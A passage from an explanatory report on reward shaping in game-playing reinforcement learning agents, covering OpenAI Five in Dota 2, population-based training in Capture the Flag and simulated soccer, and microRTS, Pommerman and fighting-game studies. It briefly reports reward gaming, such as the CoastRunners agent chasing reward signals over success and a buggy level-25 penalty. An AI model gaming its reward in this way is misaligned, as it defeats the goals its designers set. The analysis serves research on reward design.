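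The reward may have encouraged the agents to gamble on an early win. Under the rule that OpenAI published in 2018, the time factor shrank all rewards, including the 10 points for destroying the Ancient and winning. A victory at minute 20 was then worth 3.6 points to each hero, while a defeat at minute 45 cost only 1.0. Consider a plan that wins at minute 20 with probability p and otherwise loses at minute 45. Ignoring gold, towers and discounting, it has a positive expected reward if

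3.6p − 1.0(1 − p) > 0,

which means p > 22%. An even game has an expected reward of about zero, so this gamble would earn more than careful play that wins half the time. Under the later rule, which kept 5 of the 10 points at full value, the threshold is about 45%, and the gamble makes much less sense. If both descriptions of the rule are exact, the later agents had a weaker incentive to rush.

The early aggression has other possible explanations, including the extra couriers that the rules allowed at the time. Viewers who discussed OpenAI's benchmark match of August 5, 2018 online disagreed about whether the aggression was a flaw. One suspected that the training method made it hard to learn long-range planning, and mentioned reports that the agents had no coherent strategy in the middle and end of the third game. Another asked whether attacking early might be optimal. The third game is poor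 evidence either way, because the audience had picked the agents' heroes.

The agents' inability to recover did not last. In October 2018 they beat Team Lithium in games of 49 and 48 minutes. Berner and colleagues write that later agents avoided fights when they were behind and gathered resources instead. But the agents still relied heavily on large group battles, and their style kept many of its early characteristics. Group fighting is therefore the best candidate for a lasting effect of the early training. It may have other causes, since kills earned gold and experience throughout training and human teams fight in groups too.

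Comparing Rerun's play with OpenAI Five's might have settled the matter, because Rerun never had a horizon as short as the 60 seconds OpenAI Five started with. However, Berner and colleagues do not compare the two agents' styles. They do report that when successive versions of Rerun were shown the first game against the world champions, their estimates of the probability of winning converged on those of OpenAI Five, which had played it. The two agents therefore came to judge that game in nearly the same way despite their different reward schedules, though they could still have played it differently.

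### From stealing kills to sharing them

Selfishness is the early habit most clearly linked to a temporary setting. According to Quartz's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (2018), the agents at first learned to "steal kills from each other" and began to cooperate once OpenAI turned up team spirit. The article reads as if this change happened within a match, whereas OpenAI raised team spirit over the course of training. The claim about kills is in the reporter's words, not a developer's, but OpenAI engineer Christy Dennison gave a similar account in Stockhead's *Bill Gates hails huge milestone for AI as bot team beats humans*, saying that the five agents "start out completely selfish". The published schedule for that system starts at a team spirit of 0.2, which is close to selfish.

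By the sharing formula, a hero that takes a reward from a teammate gains 1 − τ of its raw value. Stealing the 1.6-point kill from the earlier example gains a hero 1.28 points at τ = 0.2 but only 0.05 at τ = 0.97. Counting only the penalty for death, a hero that dies in a teammate's place loses 0.8 points at τ = 0.2 and nothing at τ = 1.

People who played against or alongside the agents noticed the difference. Blitz, a professional commentator who had played against the June 2018 agents, told OpenAI that they felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". In 2019, after the agents had trained with fully shared rewards for months, OpenAI let people play alongside them. The commentator Sheever said of a hero controlled by an agent, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". OpenAI had not trained the agents to play with humans and was surprised at how well it worked.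 Still, Sheever's impression does not show whether the agent sacrificed its hero or misjudged a fight, and Irpan's point about how much the heroes saw of one another applies here too.

If these reports are right, agents lost a habit from the first phase of training once its reward was almost gone. This is limited evidence about removed rewards in general, because the agents had another reason to change. Fully shared rewards do not penalize stealing kills, but winning still depends on who gets the gold. Agents would have no such reason to drop an early habit that does not hurt their chances in the final game.

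The June 2018 agents also gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which usually get the lowest priority in human teams. OpenAI explained that this made the team's damage peak sooner. The habit could also be left over from early training, when team spirit was low and every hero had good reason to collect gold for itself. Later agents concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as humans do. This change could mean that a leftover habit had faded, or just that the agents had become better at long games.

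The June 2018 agents' last-hitting suggests that they did not simply do whatever earned an immediate reward. Last hits brought a hero one of its most frequent hand-made rewards, yet Blitz estimated that the agents were about average at them for Dota players. OpenAI attributed this to the agents grouping up to attack towers, which takes time away from collecting gold, and saw this sacrifice as a sign that they were planning far ahead. But towers had their own hand-made reward, so the agents may only have preferred one such reward to another.

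### Lanes, Roshan and wards

OpenAI heavily penalized heroes for leaving their assigned lanes, to try to stop them from moving as a group of five. At the final weight of 0.15 points per second, a hero that spent a minute in the wrong lane at the start of a game lost 9 points, which equaled the reward for 1,500 gold and was more than the 5 points for a win. The later test without lane assignments compared only ratings, so it does not show whether the heroes had gone back to moving as a group.

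The heroes could see their assignments during training, and in matches OpenAI allowed every hero in every lane. An agent could therefore have learned to spread out when told to and to group up whenever it was allowed. OpenAI's June 2018 post, which describes the penalty, also lists the "5-hero push" among the advanced strategies at which the agents had become proficient. The penalty applied for only part of each training game, so the agents were free to group up later in the game. Five heroes in one lane may be in a trap or carrying out a good plan, depending on the stage of the game, so footage of the finished agent grouping up would not show that the early trap had survived.

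Berner and colleagues give a clearer example of agents keeping an early habit after its cause was gone. Early in training, agents were too weak to kill the monster Roshan and learned to stay away from it. By the time they were strong enough, they no longer tried. The later reward scheme gave every hero 5 points for the Aegis that Roshan drops, as much as for a win, but a reward has no effect on an agent that never comes across it. The team therefore varied Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value in training games, so that agents sometimes found it easy to kill. The habit came from the agents' early weakness and not from a temporary reward, but the effect of a temporary reward could persist in the same way, because an agent that stops trying an action never finds out that it has become worthwhile.

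Some odd habits have nothing to do with rewards. In a Reddit question session opened by OpenAI team member nadipity in April 2019, a player asked why the agents placed four wards, items that reveal part of the map, on the same spot. A hand-written script bought the wards, and the developers' theory was that a hero with no free item slots got rid of them to make room for something more valuable. Another team member thought the agents had placed wards much better in August 2018. OpenAI's reward list contains no term for placing wards, but someone who didn't know about the script could easily mistake this habit for a trace of an early reward.

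### The leftover team-spirit numbers

When the team set 128 leftover numbers to zero, the agent's win rate rose to about 55% while its shaped reward stayed about the same. This is more direct evidence of a gap between that reward and winning than any observation of style, because the team measured the win rate itself, whereas a habit such as group fighting might help or hurt the agent's chances.

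The details make it more surprising that training missed the improvement. The numbers, a vector E, went into a layer of the network together with the real observations g_r. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias B, which is another list of learned numbers:

W[g_r, E] + B = W[g_r, 0] + (W[0, E] + B).

Since E was the same in every situation, it only shifted the bias. Training could therefore have reached the better agent by adjusting either E or B, but it did neither.

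The effect was small, since a 55% win rate corresponds to a little over 1 point on the team's rating scale. The developers said in the 2019 question session that the agents won 55 to 56% of evenly matched games when they started on the Radiant side, so zeroing the numbers helped about as much as having the better starting position. Berner and colleagues do not say how many games they played to measure this. If they played 750, as in their routine evaluations, luck alone would produce a win rate of at least 55% only about once in 300 tries.

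The claim by Berner and colleagues that the reward stayed about the same is less secure. The reward for a win or loss varies by about 5 points from game to game, and gold, kills and towers add more variation. An increase of 0.5 in the average reward, which the extra wins alone would bring, could easily be hidden by this variation. The changed agent may therefore have earned slightly more reward, but too little for training to detect. Even then, the shaped reward gave a weaker signal than the result of the game.

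The team found this improvement by accident, so there may be others like it. The numbers are left over from an early experiment with team spirit, but they are not a habit that an early reward taught the agent. Training failed to correct them even though they lost the agent some games, and the rewards that stayed until the end made those losses hard to detect.

### The Divine Rapier

The Divine Rapier item made Rerun worse but not OpenAI Five, and the order of changes seems to have mattered. Berner and colleagues, who discuss the case under the heading "Learning path dependency", suspect that full reward sharing kept OpenAI Five from getting worse.

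A rough calculation suggests that full sharing would have helped only a little. Suppose that the Rapier earns whoever holds it an extra raw reward of X and is equally likely to end up with any of the ten heroes. A particular hero then gets these shares, including the subtraction of the enemy's average:

| Who holds the Rapier | Chance | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hero itself | 10% | 0.36X | 0.2X |
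| A teammate | 40% | 0.16X | 0.2X |
| An enemy | 50% | −0.2X | −0.2X |

The average is zero at both τ = 0.8 and τ = 1, but the variance falls from 0.0432X² to 0.04X², or about 7%. Most of the uncertainty is about which team has the item, and sharing within a team does not affect that. The reduction would be larger starting from τ = 0.3, as Rerun did, or if the item mostly passed between teammates. A hero loses no reward directly by dropping the Rapier, because OpenAI did not take back the reward for gold when a hero lost what it had bought. All of X therefore has to come from what the holder does with the item.

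The runs also differed in how the Rapier was introduced. OpenAI Five had trained for nearly five months before it had access to the item, and the team introduced new features gradually whenever possible, starting with a small share of training games. Rerun had the final set of items from the beginning. An inexperienced agent may use a powerful and easily lost item badly. If that is the reason, the case is still an example of path dependency, but it is not evidence about reward sharing.

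### Whether strong play excuses a flawed reward

In its June 2018 post, OpenAI disclosed several bugs in the code for the agents that had beaten amateur teams, including one that caused "a large negative reward for reaching level 25". Heroes get stronger as they gain levels, so gaining them is part of playing well. One reader took the agents' good play despite such a faulty reward as a hopeful sign about AI goals in general, because many people fear that a small mistake in an agent's goal will lead to disaster as the agent gets better at pursuing it. The reader conceded that one case was hardly conclusive. A reply noted that the many other shaped rewards may have helped the agents learn reasonable play anyway.

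The bug may have been less serious than it sounds. Level 25 was the highest level at the time, and heroes usually reach it only late in a long game. The four June 2018 matches that Berner and colleagues list lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, so the penalty may seldom have applied in games like these. In longer training games it would have given heroes a reason to finish early or avoid experience, but OpenAI's published evidence doesn't show whether this contributed to the agents' hurried style. OpenAI published nothing on how often heroes reached level 25, and its comparison of the old code with a corrected version doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the corrected version included other changes, such as a fix for rare crashes during training.

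The opposing view is that the structure of the game hid the flaws. Subtracting the enemy's rewards does hide some flaws, because if all ten heroes reach level 25, the penalties cancel and the average reward looks normal. But each hero still gains by avoiding its own penalty, so the incentive to play badly remains. In a competitive game, the opponent limits the damage, because a team that refuses experience to avoid the penalty becomes weaker, loses towers and fights, and receives less reward.

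OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that put collecting reward signals ahead of other measures of success. Unlike the opponents in Dota 2, its opponents were not learning alongside it to take advantage of this. Even in Dota 2, though, an opponent with the same faulty reward may share the agent's blind spots.

The hand-made rewards, most of which were for things that help to win, explain OpenAI Five's strong play better than the reward for winning does. The buildings that a team has to destroy to win were worth almost four times as much as the win itself, before the time factor was applied. This makes OpenAI Five a weak test of how badly a goal can go wrong. Its builders knew the game well and chose rewards that were roughly right, and the known mistakes were minor or rarely mattered.

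The public games in April 2019 were a limited test for remaining flaws. OpenAI Five lost 42 of the 4,117 games that human teams played to the end, or about 1%, to 29 different teams. If its rewards had left it with an obvious weakness, the 3,193 teams that tried would probably have exploited it more often. But the teams had four days to look for one, and Gleave and colleagues found serious weaknesses in the released wrestling agents only by training opponents against them for millions of steps. OpenAI did not report a similar test for its Dota 2 agent.

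The reader who saw the level-25 bug as a hopeful sign suggested a more informative experiment, which is to deliberately distort a reward function by increasing amounts until the agent's behaviour breaks down. In Dota 2 this would have meant training many agents with different reward weights, but Berner and colleagues lacked the resources even to repeat most of their small experiments.

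## Reward weights set by selection instead of by hand

Population-based training trains a few dozen agents at the same time, each with its own weights on the hand-made rewards. Training many agents with different weights was too expensive for OpenAI to do with Dota 2. Every so often, the training program replaces an agent that loses too many matches with a slightly altered copy of one that wins more. Engineers still choose which events earn a reward, but they don't schedule changes to the weights, which change during training as those of the winning agents spread.

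DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the method in two team games. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses it to train agents for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooter Quake III Arena. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) uses it to train agents for simulated soccer with two players a side.

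### One loop inside another

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. Agent p tries to maximize

J_inner = E[ Σ γᵗ · w_p(ρₜ) ],

where ρₜ is the game event at step t and w_p is the agent's own table of rewards for such events. The outer loop has a different objective,

J_outer = the probability that agent p's team wins,

which depends on the table w_p only through the policy that the inner loop learns from it. The procedure runs as follows:

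1. Each agent starts with a random network and random reward weights.
2. The agents play one another in mixed teams, and each updates its network to earn more of its own weighted reward.
3. The results of the matches update each agent's Elo rating, a score from chess that predicts how often one player will beat another. The weighted rewards have no influence on this rating.
4. The program compares an agent with another one picked at random. If its predicted win rate is too low, it takes over the other's network and settings.
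5. The program changes a few of the inherited settings by 20% up or down, and learning resumes. The agent then has a waiting period before it can change again.

An agent can therefore collect a lot of reward by its own table and still be replaced in step 4. OpenAI Five's training had no such check, which may be why the improvement from setting the leftover team-spirit numbers to zero was missed. Under the soccer rule, the old version would have been due for replacement because it won only about 45% of games against the new one, but some agent would first have had to find the improvement by chance.

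| | Capture the Flag | Simulated soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the population | 30 | 32 |
| Rewards with their own weights | 13 game events | 2 for goals, 2 dense |
| Discount factor | Fixed at 0.99 | Adjustable, in some versions one for each reward |
| Settings taken from the winner | All | Each with a 50% chance |
| Chance that a setting then changes | 5% | 10% |
| Wait before the next change | 1,000 games | 400 million frames of learning |

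The soccer agents copied another agent when their predicted win rate against it fell below 47%. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues give the threshold as 70%, but they also write that the losing agent copies the better one. They probably mean that an agent copies another that beats it more than 70% of the time.

### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, the team that takes the other side's flag back to its own base most often in five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The 13 events with rewards include capturing, picking up and returning a flag, the same actions by a teammate or an opponent, tagging, and being tagged. The designers decided which events were good and which were bad, and each weight started at a random size between 0.1 and 10. Later changes only multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so they could never turn a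 reward into a penalty.

Winning is not one of the 13 events. It counted only in the outer loop.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared these agents with others that had no evolved rewards. One that played only itself and received +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the match learned nothing. Another was rewarded with Quake's own scoreboard points: 6 for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging an opponent with the flag, 1 each for three lesser events and nothing for the other seven. Its rating levelled off below that of strong human players. *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's announcement of the version published in *Science* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), shows the full agent passing strong humans after about 180,000 of its 450,000 training games and reaching a rating of nearly 1600. The agent rewarded only for results stayed near 500, the level of random play.

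The win-only agent's failure is weak evidence that dense rewards were necessary, because its horizon was so short. With γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, the horizon was under seven seconds in a five-minute match. One minute before the end, a win was worth about a ten-thousandth of its full value. OpenAI's win-only Dota 2 agent, which had a horizon of an hour, did learn.

The full agent also differed from the scoreboard agent in more than its rewards. It trained in a population, and its network worked on two timescales, a fast one and a slow one. A separate test comes closer to isolating the rewards. Pairs of agents collected flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents, and the researchers averaged the flags scored over 10,000 matches:

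| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, scoreboard rewards | 9 |
| Population, scoreboard rewards | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, two-timescale network | 37 |

The agents in the second and third rows had the same setup except for the rewards, so evolving the weights raised the score by more than 60%. The test measured how well a pair collects flags, not how often it wins against opponents. The scoreboard was also a weak baseline, since Quake's developers had not designed it for teaching and its weights never changed. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test a schedule that an engineer had written for training.

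"Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning" reports how three of the 13 weights changed during training. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag doubled. Agents often followed teammates midway through training but mostly stopped later, and they defended their home base more often towards the end, when the penalty for captures had grown.

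### Four rewards, four horizons

The soccer players of Liu and colleagues had much simpler bodies than the humanoid wrestlers: a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head, which could accelerate, turn and jump. A match lasted up to 45 seconds and ended with the first goal. Each agent had one reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding, plus two dense rewards, for its own speed towards the ball and for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. In the most elaborate version, each of these four channels j had its own weight α_j and its own discount factor γ_j:

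J = E[ Σ_j α_j Σₜ γ_jᵗ r_j,ₜ ].

Separate discount factors for each reward let an agent plan far ahead for goals and only a short way ahead for running to the ball. OpenAI Five had a single discount factor, γ, so lengthening its horizon lengthened it for every reward, including gold and towers.

The discount factor γ acts as a second weight. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the discounted total of a reward given at every step by four fifths, even if the reward's weight α_j stays the same.

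During training, the reward for running to the ball soon lost weight relative to the other rewards, and its horizon shortened once agents had learned to move. The horizons for goals and for driving the ball forward grew longer. The penalty for conceding first fell towards zero, so that losing was hardly worse for an agent than drawing, then rose again near the end of training, when agents began to defend.

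Liu and colleagues conclude that each agent's reward became more aligned with the team's objective. The reward for running to the ball encourages both teammates to chase it at once, leaving nobody free for a pass, while a goal rewards both teammates. Shifting weight from chasing to goals therefore had some of the same effect as when OpenAI's engineers raised team spirit by hand.

The agents' play changed in the same direction. Teammates first crowded around the ball and later spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. The researchers also set up a situation where passing was clearly the better choice and ran it 100 times with the teammate on each side. After 5 billion steps of training, the pair completed 0 passes with the teammate on one side and 31 on the other. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56, respectively.

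To find out what each component contributed, Liu and colleagues added them one at a time and measured the average goal difference against three reference teams:

- Copying and altering agents began after 2 billion steps, as the rules allowed, and quickly improved play.
- With dense rewards, agents soon began to beat a team that moved at random.
- Giving the agents memory brought the point at which they drew level with the reference teams forward from about 35 to 22 billion steps.
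- Separate channels with their own discounts got agents to a goal difference of +0.2 after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, although the version without them finished higher.

In a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, the team without dense rewards came last and a team with separate channels came first. The two ways of measuring give different results for the channels partly because a team's performance depends on its opponents. The three reference teams formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A avoided defeat against B in 59.7% of games, B against C in 71.1%, and C against A in 65.3%.

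The experiment shows that dense rewards helped and that their weights changed. It can't show that the changes made the agents better, because none of these versions had dense rewards with fixed weights. Agents with fixed weights might also have stopped crowding the ball once they were good enough to score by passing.

### Whether the dense rewards disappeared

In neither game did selection remove the dense rewards altogether. The finished soccer agents' forecasts of future reward still came mainly from the two dense channels at the start of a match, and the goal channels took over only when one team had a clear advantage. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, found something similar with realistic humanoid bodies and the same general method. In a match they analysed in detail, the reward for moving towards the ball dominated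 the agent's forecast overall, after six weeks of training. (A large share of the forecast need not mean a large influence on play. A reward that an agent expects whatever it does has no effect on its choices.)

In Capture the Flag, the inner loop had no reward for winning, so removing every hand-made reward would have left it with nothing to learn from. Even removing one reward was nearly impossible by mutation. An agent had at most about 450 chances to change its settings in 450,000 games, and each weight had a 5% chance of changing each time, which gives about 22 changes. If all of them had been 20% cuts, the weight would still have kept 0.7% of its original size, and in practice increases were as likely as cuts. Selection could favour agents that started with a low weight, but it could not bring a weight to zero quickly, whereas the wrestlers' schedule did so in 500 iterations.

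These results show that strong play does not require phasing out every dense reward, which fits OpenAI Five's record. They don't contradict the wrestling experiment, because driving the ball towards the goal is most of what it takes to score, whereas standing still is not most of what it takes to win a wrestling match.

Selection on results might also have kept the wrestlers from avoiding attacks. An Elo rating counts a draw as half a win, so attacking improves the rating if it succeeds more than half the time. Under the full dense reward, an attack had to succeed an estimated 87% of the time to be worthwhile. A wrestler with a smaller standing bonus would then have won more often, and its reward weights would have spread. Bansal and colleagues instead had to set the length of the dense phase in advance, and they made it twice as long for Kick and Defend as for sumo.

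### What match results cannot reveal

Selection compares agents by their current performance, and Jaderberg and colleagues list this "greedy" character among the method's limitations. If cutting a dense reward made an agent worse for a while and better later, the program in the soccer setup could overwrite that agent before the benefit appeared, if its predicted win rate was below 47% at the next comparison. The dense weights that remained at the end may therefore have been useful only in the short run. Some may not have been useful at all, since a weight that no longer affects play can drift in either direction, or spread because it belonged to an agent with a good network.

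Copying also passes on the network, so an agent that inherits a policy learned under a heavy reward for chasing the ball starts with that policy's behavior, whatever its new reward weights are.

Selection can go wrong in team games when ratings come from teams that mix different agents, as they did in both Capture the Flag and the 2019 soccer study. In the earlier example of two teammates, a program that compared whole pairs would choose spreading out over grouping up. But if teams are mixed and almost the whole population groups up, an agent that spreads out gets a lower rating and is likely to be overwritten. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their 2021 humanoid study by forming each team from two copies of the same agent.

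Selection does not penalize a weakness that no agent in the population exploits. After six hours, two professional game testers learned to beat the Capture the Flag agents consistently on one fixed map by working out the agents' preferred routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. The choice of opponents can also affect what a team learns more than the reward does. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), teams learned high pressing or stronger defence depending on their hand-made rewards. But when the population included the football simulator's built-in AI, the trained team settled on one fixed strategy under every reward scheme.

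The evidence on how weights move also comes from few runs. Liu and colleagues repeated one soccer setup with three random seeds and reported consistent changes in the entropy bonus and the learning rate of the value estimate, but not in the reward weights. The 2021 study is the most careful of these comparisons, with three populations of 16 agents for each of four training schemes. Agents that had learned basic skills in drills but received rewards only for goals scored some goals but could not get up after a fall. Agents given two extra rewards for teamwork, one for kicking towards a teammate and one for covering more of the pitch, played worse than the standard ones and moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Liu and colleagues suspect that 16 agents were too few to tune the extra weights. Designers therefore still have to choose the rewards when selection sets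 the weights, and each new reward makes the search harder.

Selection also takes a lot of computation. If each of the 30 Capture the Flag agents played 450,000 games, with four agents in each game, the population played for about 32 years of game time. The humanoid project used 4,096 processors to simulate matches. *Sample Factory* (2020) describes a first-person shooter example that used less computation. Eight agents with evolving reward weights, each trained on a single server with 36 processor cores and four graphics processors, played for about 18 simulated years in total. In 100 matches against the best agent trained on scripted bots, the best of the eight won 78 and lost 3, but this test compared training opponents, not ways of setting the weights.

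More recent work on learned rewards often has an easier target. In the two-level methods that Bahrpeyma reviews, the outer level adjusts the added reward to raise the true return. Some of these methods, such as one published by Hu and colleagues in 2020, calculate which way to move the weights instead of relying on random changes. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses an evolutionary outer loop, but it judges each set of weights by a validation score. Such a score is a fixed measure for a single learner, but in self-play the opponents change along with the agent, so an agent's win rate can stay at 50% while the whole population gets better or worse. Straka and colleagues, who trained an agent to play Generals.io against other players, avoided having to choose weights by rewarding only the result.

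## Later experiments in other games

After 2019, researchers tried temporary and permanent hand-made rewards in strategy games, fighting games, football and drone racing, with far less computing power than OpenAI had used for Dota 2. None of them compared versions of the same self-play agent trained with no hand-made reward, a temporary one, and a permanent one. The closest study did not use self-play, but it found that a habit persisted after the help that caused it was removed.

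### A helper that learns from the extra reward

The game was microRTS, a small real-time strategy game built for research, in which two players gather resources, build units and fight on a grid. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, kept the shaped reward away from the agent they cared about. Their main agent learned only from the true reward, while a second agent, the helper, learned from a shaped one. At each step the helper chose the action with probability ε, and otherwise the main agent did. Both learned from the same games. To learn from an action that the other agent chose, each scaled its update by

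ρ = π(a | s) / π_b(a | s),

which is the probability its own policy gave to the action, divided by the probability under the policy that chose it. An action that the main agent would have taken half as often as the helper counted half as much. (As in PPO, the algorithm also limits how far ρ can push an update.)

ε stayed at 0.95 for a while and then fell in a straight line to zero. The short schedule held it there for 800,000 steps and lowered it over the next million, and the long schedule took 2 million and 7 million. This resembles the wrestlers' annealing, except that the helper's control over the actions fades, not a bonus. The main agent's forecasts of future reward never contain a bonus that later disappears. Whatever the helper leaves behind has to be in the main agent's policy, including how much that policy explores.

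Huang and Ontañón used three tasks and trained each kind of agent ten times on each:

- Attacking: the true reward is +1 for each valid attack. The helper also got a reward for moving closer to the enemy base.
- Building combat units: the true reward is +1 for each unit. The helper got +7 for each unit and +1 each for gathering a resource, delivering it and constructing a building.
- Beating a bot that acts at random but favours attacking and gathering: the true reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The helper got +5 for a win, +7 for each combat unit and smaller rewards for gathering, building, attacking and approaching the enemy.

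The table gives the average true reward at the end of training.

| Training | Attacking | Building combat units | Beating the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward throughout | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short guidance | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

Agents with the shaped reward hardly ever beat the bot, probably because a single combat unit earned them more than a win. In a typical game, one of these agents had gathered resources and built an army but still had not won at tick 6,000 of the game clock. An agent with long guidance was about to win at tick 440 by sending its workers straight at the enemy.

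The guided agents in the table skipped the update whenever a batch of games contained no reward. Without that fix, short guidance scored only 2.95 at building units, and long guidance scored only 0.11 against the bot. Results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

The building task gives the best evidence of a lasting habit. Agents with the shaped reward gathered every resource on the map before they built any combat units, probably because gathering was the easiest reward to find. Agents with short guidance did the same at first, got worse for a while as the helper was phased out, and ended up gathering and building at the same time. In Huang and Ontañón's example, the guided agent had three combat units at tick 890 and the shaped agent at tick 1,410. Agents with long guidance kept the helper's order, gathering first and building later, although they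 were never rewarded for gathering.

The habit went against the main agent's objective. With a discount factor of 0.99 and about ten ticks per decision, a unit that arrives 520 ticks late is worth about 40% less. Huang and Ontañón conclude that long guidance helps an agent find the reward reliably but also biases how it does the task. Against the bot, the agents needed long guidance. With the short schedule, they did no better than agents trained on the true reward alone.

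Huang and Ontañón noticed the habit by watching the agents but did not measure how often it occurred. It is also unclear how long training continued after the helper had withdrawn, because their listed total of 1 million steps is shorter than either schedule. The habit might have faded with more training. A self-play agent would probably face a learning opponent that could punish slow building by attacking early, but this task had none.

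A shaped reward can easily hide such problems. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a later study of the same game, agents from different training runs usually collected about the same shaped reward, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. One way of giving orders to units also earned much more shaped reward than another without winning noticeably more. The improvement OpenAI got by zeroing its leftover numbers was a case of the same problem.

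### From shaped rewards to winning in microRTS

Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, did use self-play, and phased out the hand-made rewards on a timetable. His agent, RAISocketAI, was the first trained with deep reinforcement learning to win the game's annual competition, in 2023. It had three rewards: a shaped one for events such as gathering and building, one for the result, and one for the difference in the value of the two armies. The first training run lasted 300 million steps:

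| Steps (millions) | Shaped reward | Result | Army value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 150 to 180 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 240 to 300 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The weights changed linearly between these phases. The dense rewards therefore affected training for about 80% of the run, compared with the 10 to 15% that Bansal and colleagues reported for their agents.

RAISocketAI's network forecast each of the three rewards separately, with a discount factor of 0.99 for the shaped reward and 0.999 for the other two. The algorithm calculated an advantage for each reward, then added the advantages together using the current weights. This avoids one problem with a changing reward, because lowering a weight changes only that reward's share of the sum and leaves its forecast correct.

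Goodfriend also brought the shaped reward back when he adapted the agent to new maps, raising its weight from 0 to 0.4 and lowering it to 0 again over 100 million steps. On one large map, the agent won under 10% of its games before this extra training and over 90% afterwards. The shaped reward may not have been essential to that gain, because a smaller, faster network that he trained further on the same map, with almost all the weight on the game's result, reached 85%. However, the two networks differed in design and earlier training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward schedule.

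He came closest to a comparison in a follow-up that used no shaped reward. The new agent first learned to copy the moves of Mayari, a hand-written program that had won the 2021 competition, and then trained on wins and losses alone. Against four scripted programs on eight maps, the new agent and RAISocketAI each won 88% of their games. Before it trained on wins and losses, the new agent had won 71%.

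The equal scores show that an agent can reach this level of play without a schedule of hand-made rewards. They do not isolate the effect of the rewards, because the networks and the training games also differed. The new agent needed about as much computing time (about 72 days on one graphics processor, compared with 70), and it still depended on human design because it copied a program written by a person.

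Training on the result also damaged some of what the agent had copied. On the largest map, where a game lasts about 3,500 steps, its win rate fell from 40% to 5% against Mayari and from 20% to 0% against CoacAI, the 2020 winner. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but a drop from eight wins to one is unlikely to be luck. A true objective that arrives rarely can be a poor guide for keeping skills as well as for learning them, though Goodfriend thinks a penalty for moving too far from the copied policy might have prevented the loss.

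### Tying the weight to performance

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, tied the weight of the exploration reward to the agent's results instead of a schedule. In Pommerman, two teams of two place bombs on an 11-by-11 board to eliminate each other. Walls separate the players at the start, and a bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it, sometimes killing that agent. The exploration reward was 0.1 for picking up an item and 0.005 for placing a bomb. The game reward was +1 for each dead opponent, −1 for dying and −1 for a tie.

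They combined the two in the same way as for the wrestlers, with weights α and 1 − α, but set

α = 1 − tanh(1.2x),

where x is the average number of opponents that die in a match, from 0 to 2, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With x = 0, α is 1 and only exploration counts. It falls to 0.46 at x = 0.5, to 0.17 at x = 1 and to 0.016 at x = 2.

Unlike a weight on a fixed schedule, α can rise again. The agent trained against three scripted opponents in turn, moving on each time it won 55% of its matches. The first opponent stood still, the second moved and dodged, and the third also placed bombs. After about 5 million steps the agent met the second opponent, and its results collapsed. α rose in response, and the agent went back to exploring and got past the second opponent and then the third. A comparison agent, whose α fell in a straight line, also passed the first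 opponent after about 5 million steps but never passed the second. Its exploration reward was shrinking on schedule when it needed to explore again.

The comparison used one run of each kind, and Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned linear schedule could have done better. It also ended before self-play, because they did not continue with the stuck agent. It shows how a fixed schedule can fail when the task changes, but provides no evidence about how finished agents play.

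The rule would have had a different problem in self-play, where it would never have phased out the exploration reward. If two evenly matched teams play until one is eliminated, one team loses both its players and the other loses none or one, so x lies between 1 and 1.5. α would then settle between 0.05 and 0.17 however strong the agents became, because their opponents would improve with them. Huynh and colleagues avoided this by switching to the game reward alone when self-play began.

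### Rewards kept on purpose

Does a leftover weight of a few per cent matter? Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately kept small rewards in place, and these were enough to produce visibly different fighters. The game was the one-against-one arena in Blade & Soul, a commercial online game, where a match lasts at most three minutes. All their agents received +10 for a win, −10 for a loss, and a reward for changes in health, with a full health bar worth 10. Three styles came from small additions:

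| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step (0.1 seconds) | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average match | 66.6 seconds | 91.7 seconds | 179.9 seconds |

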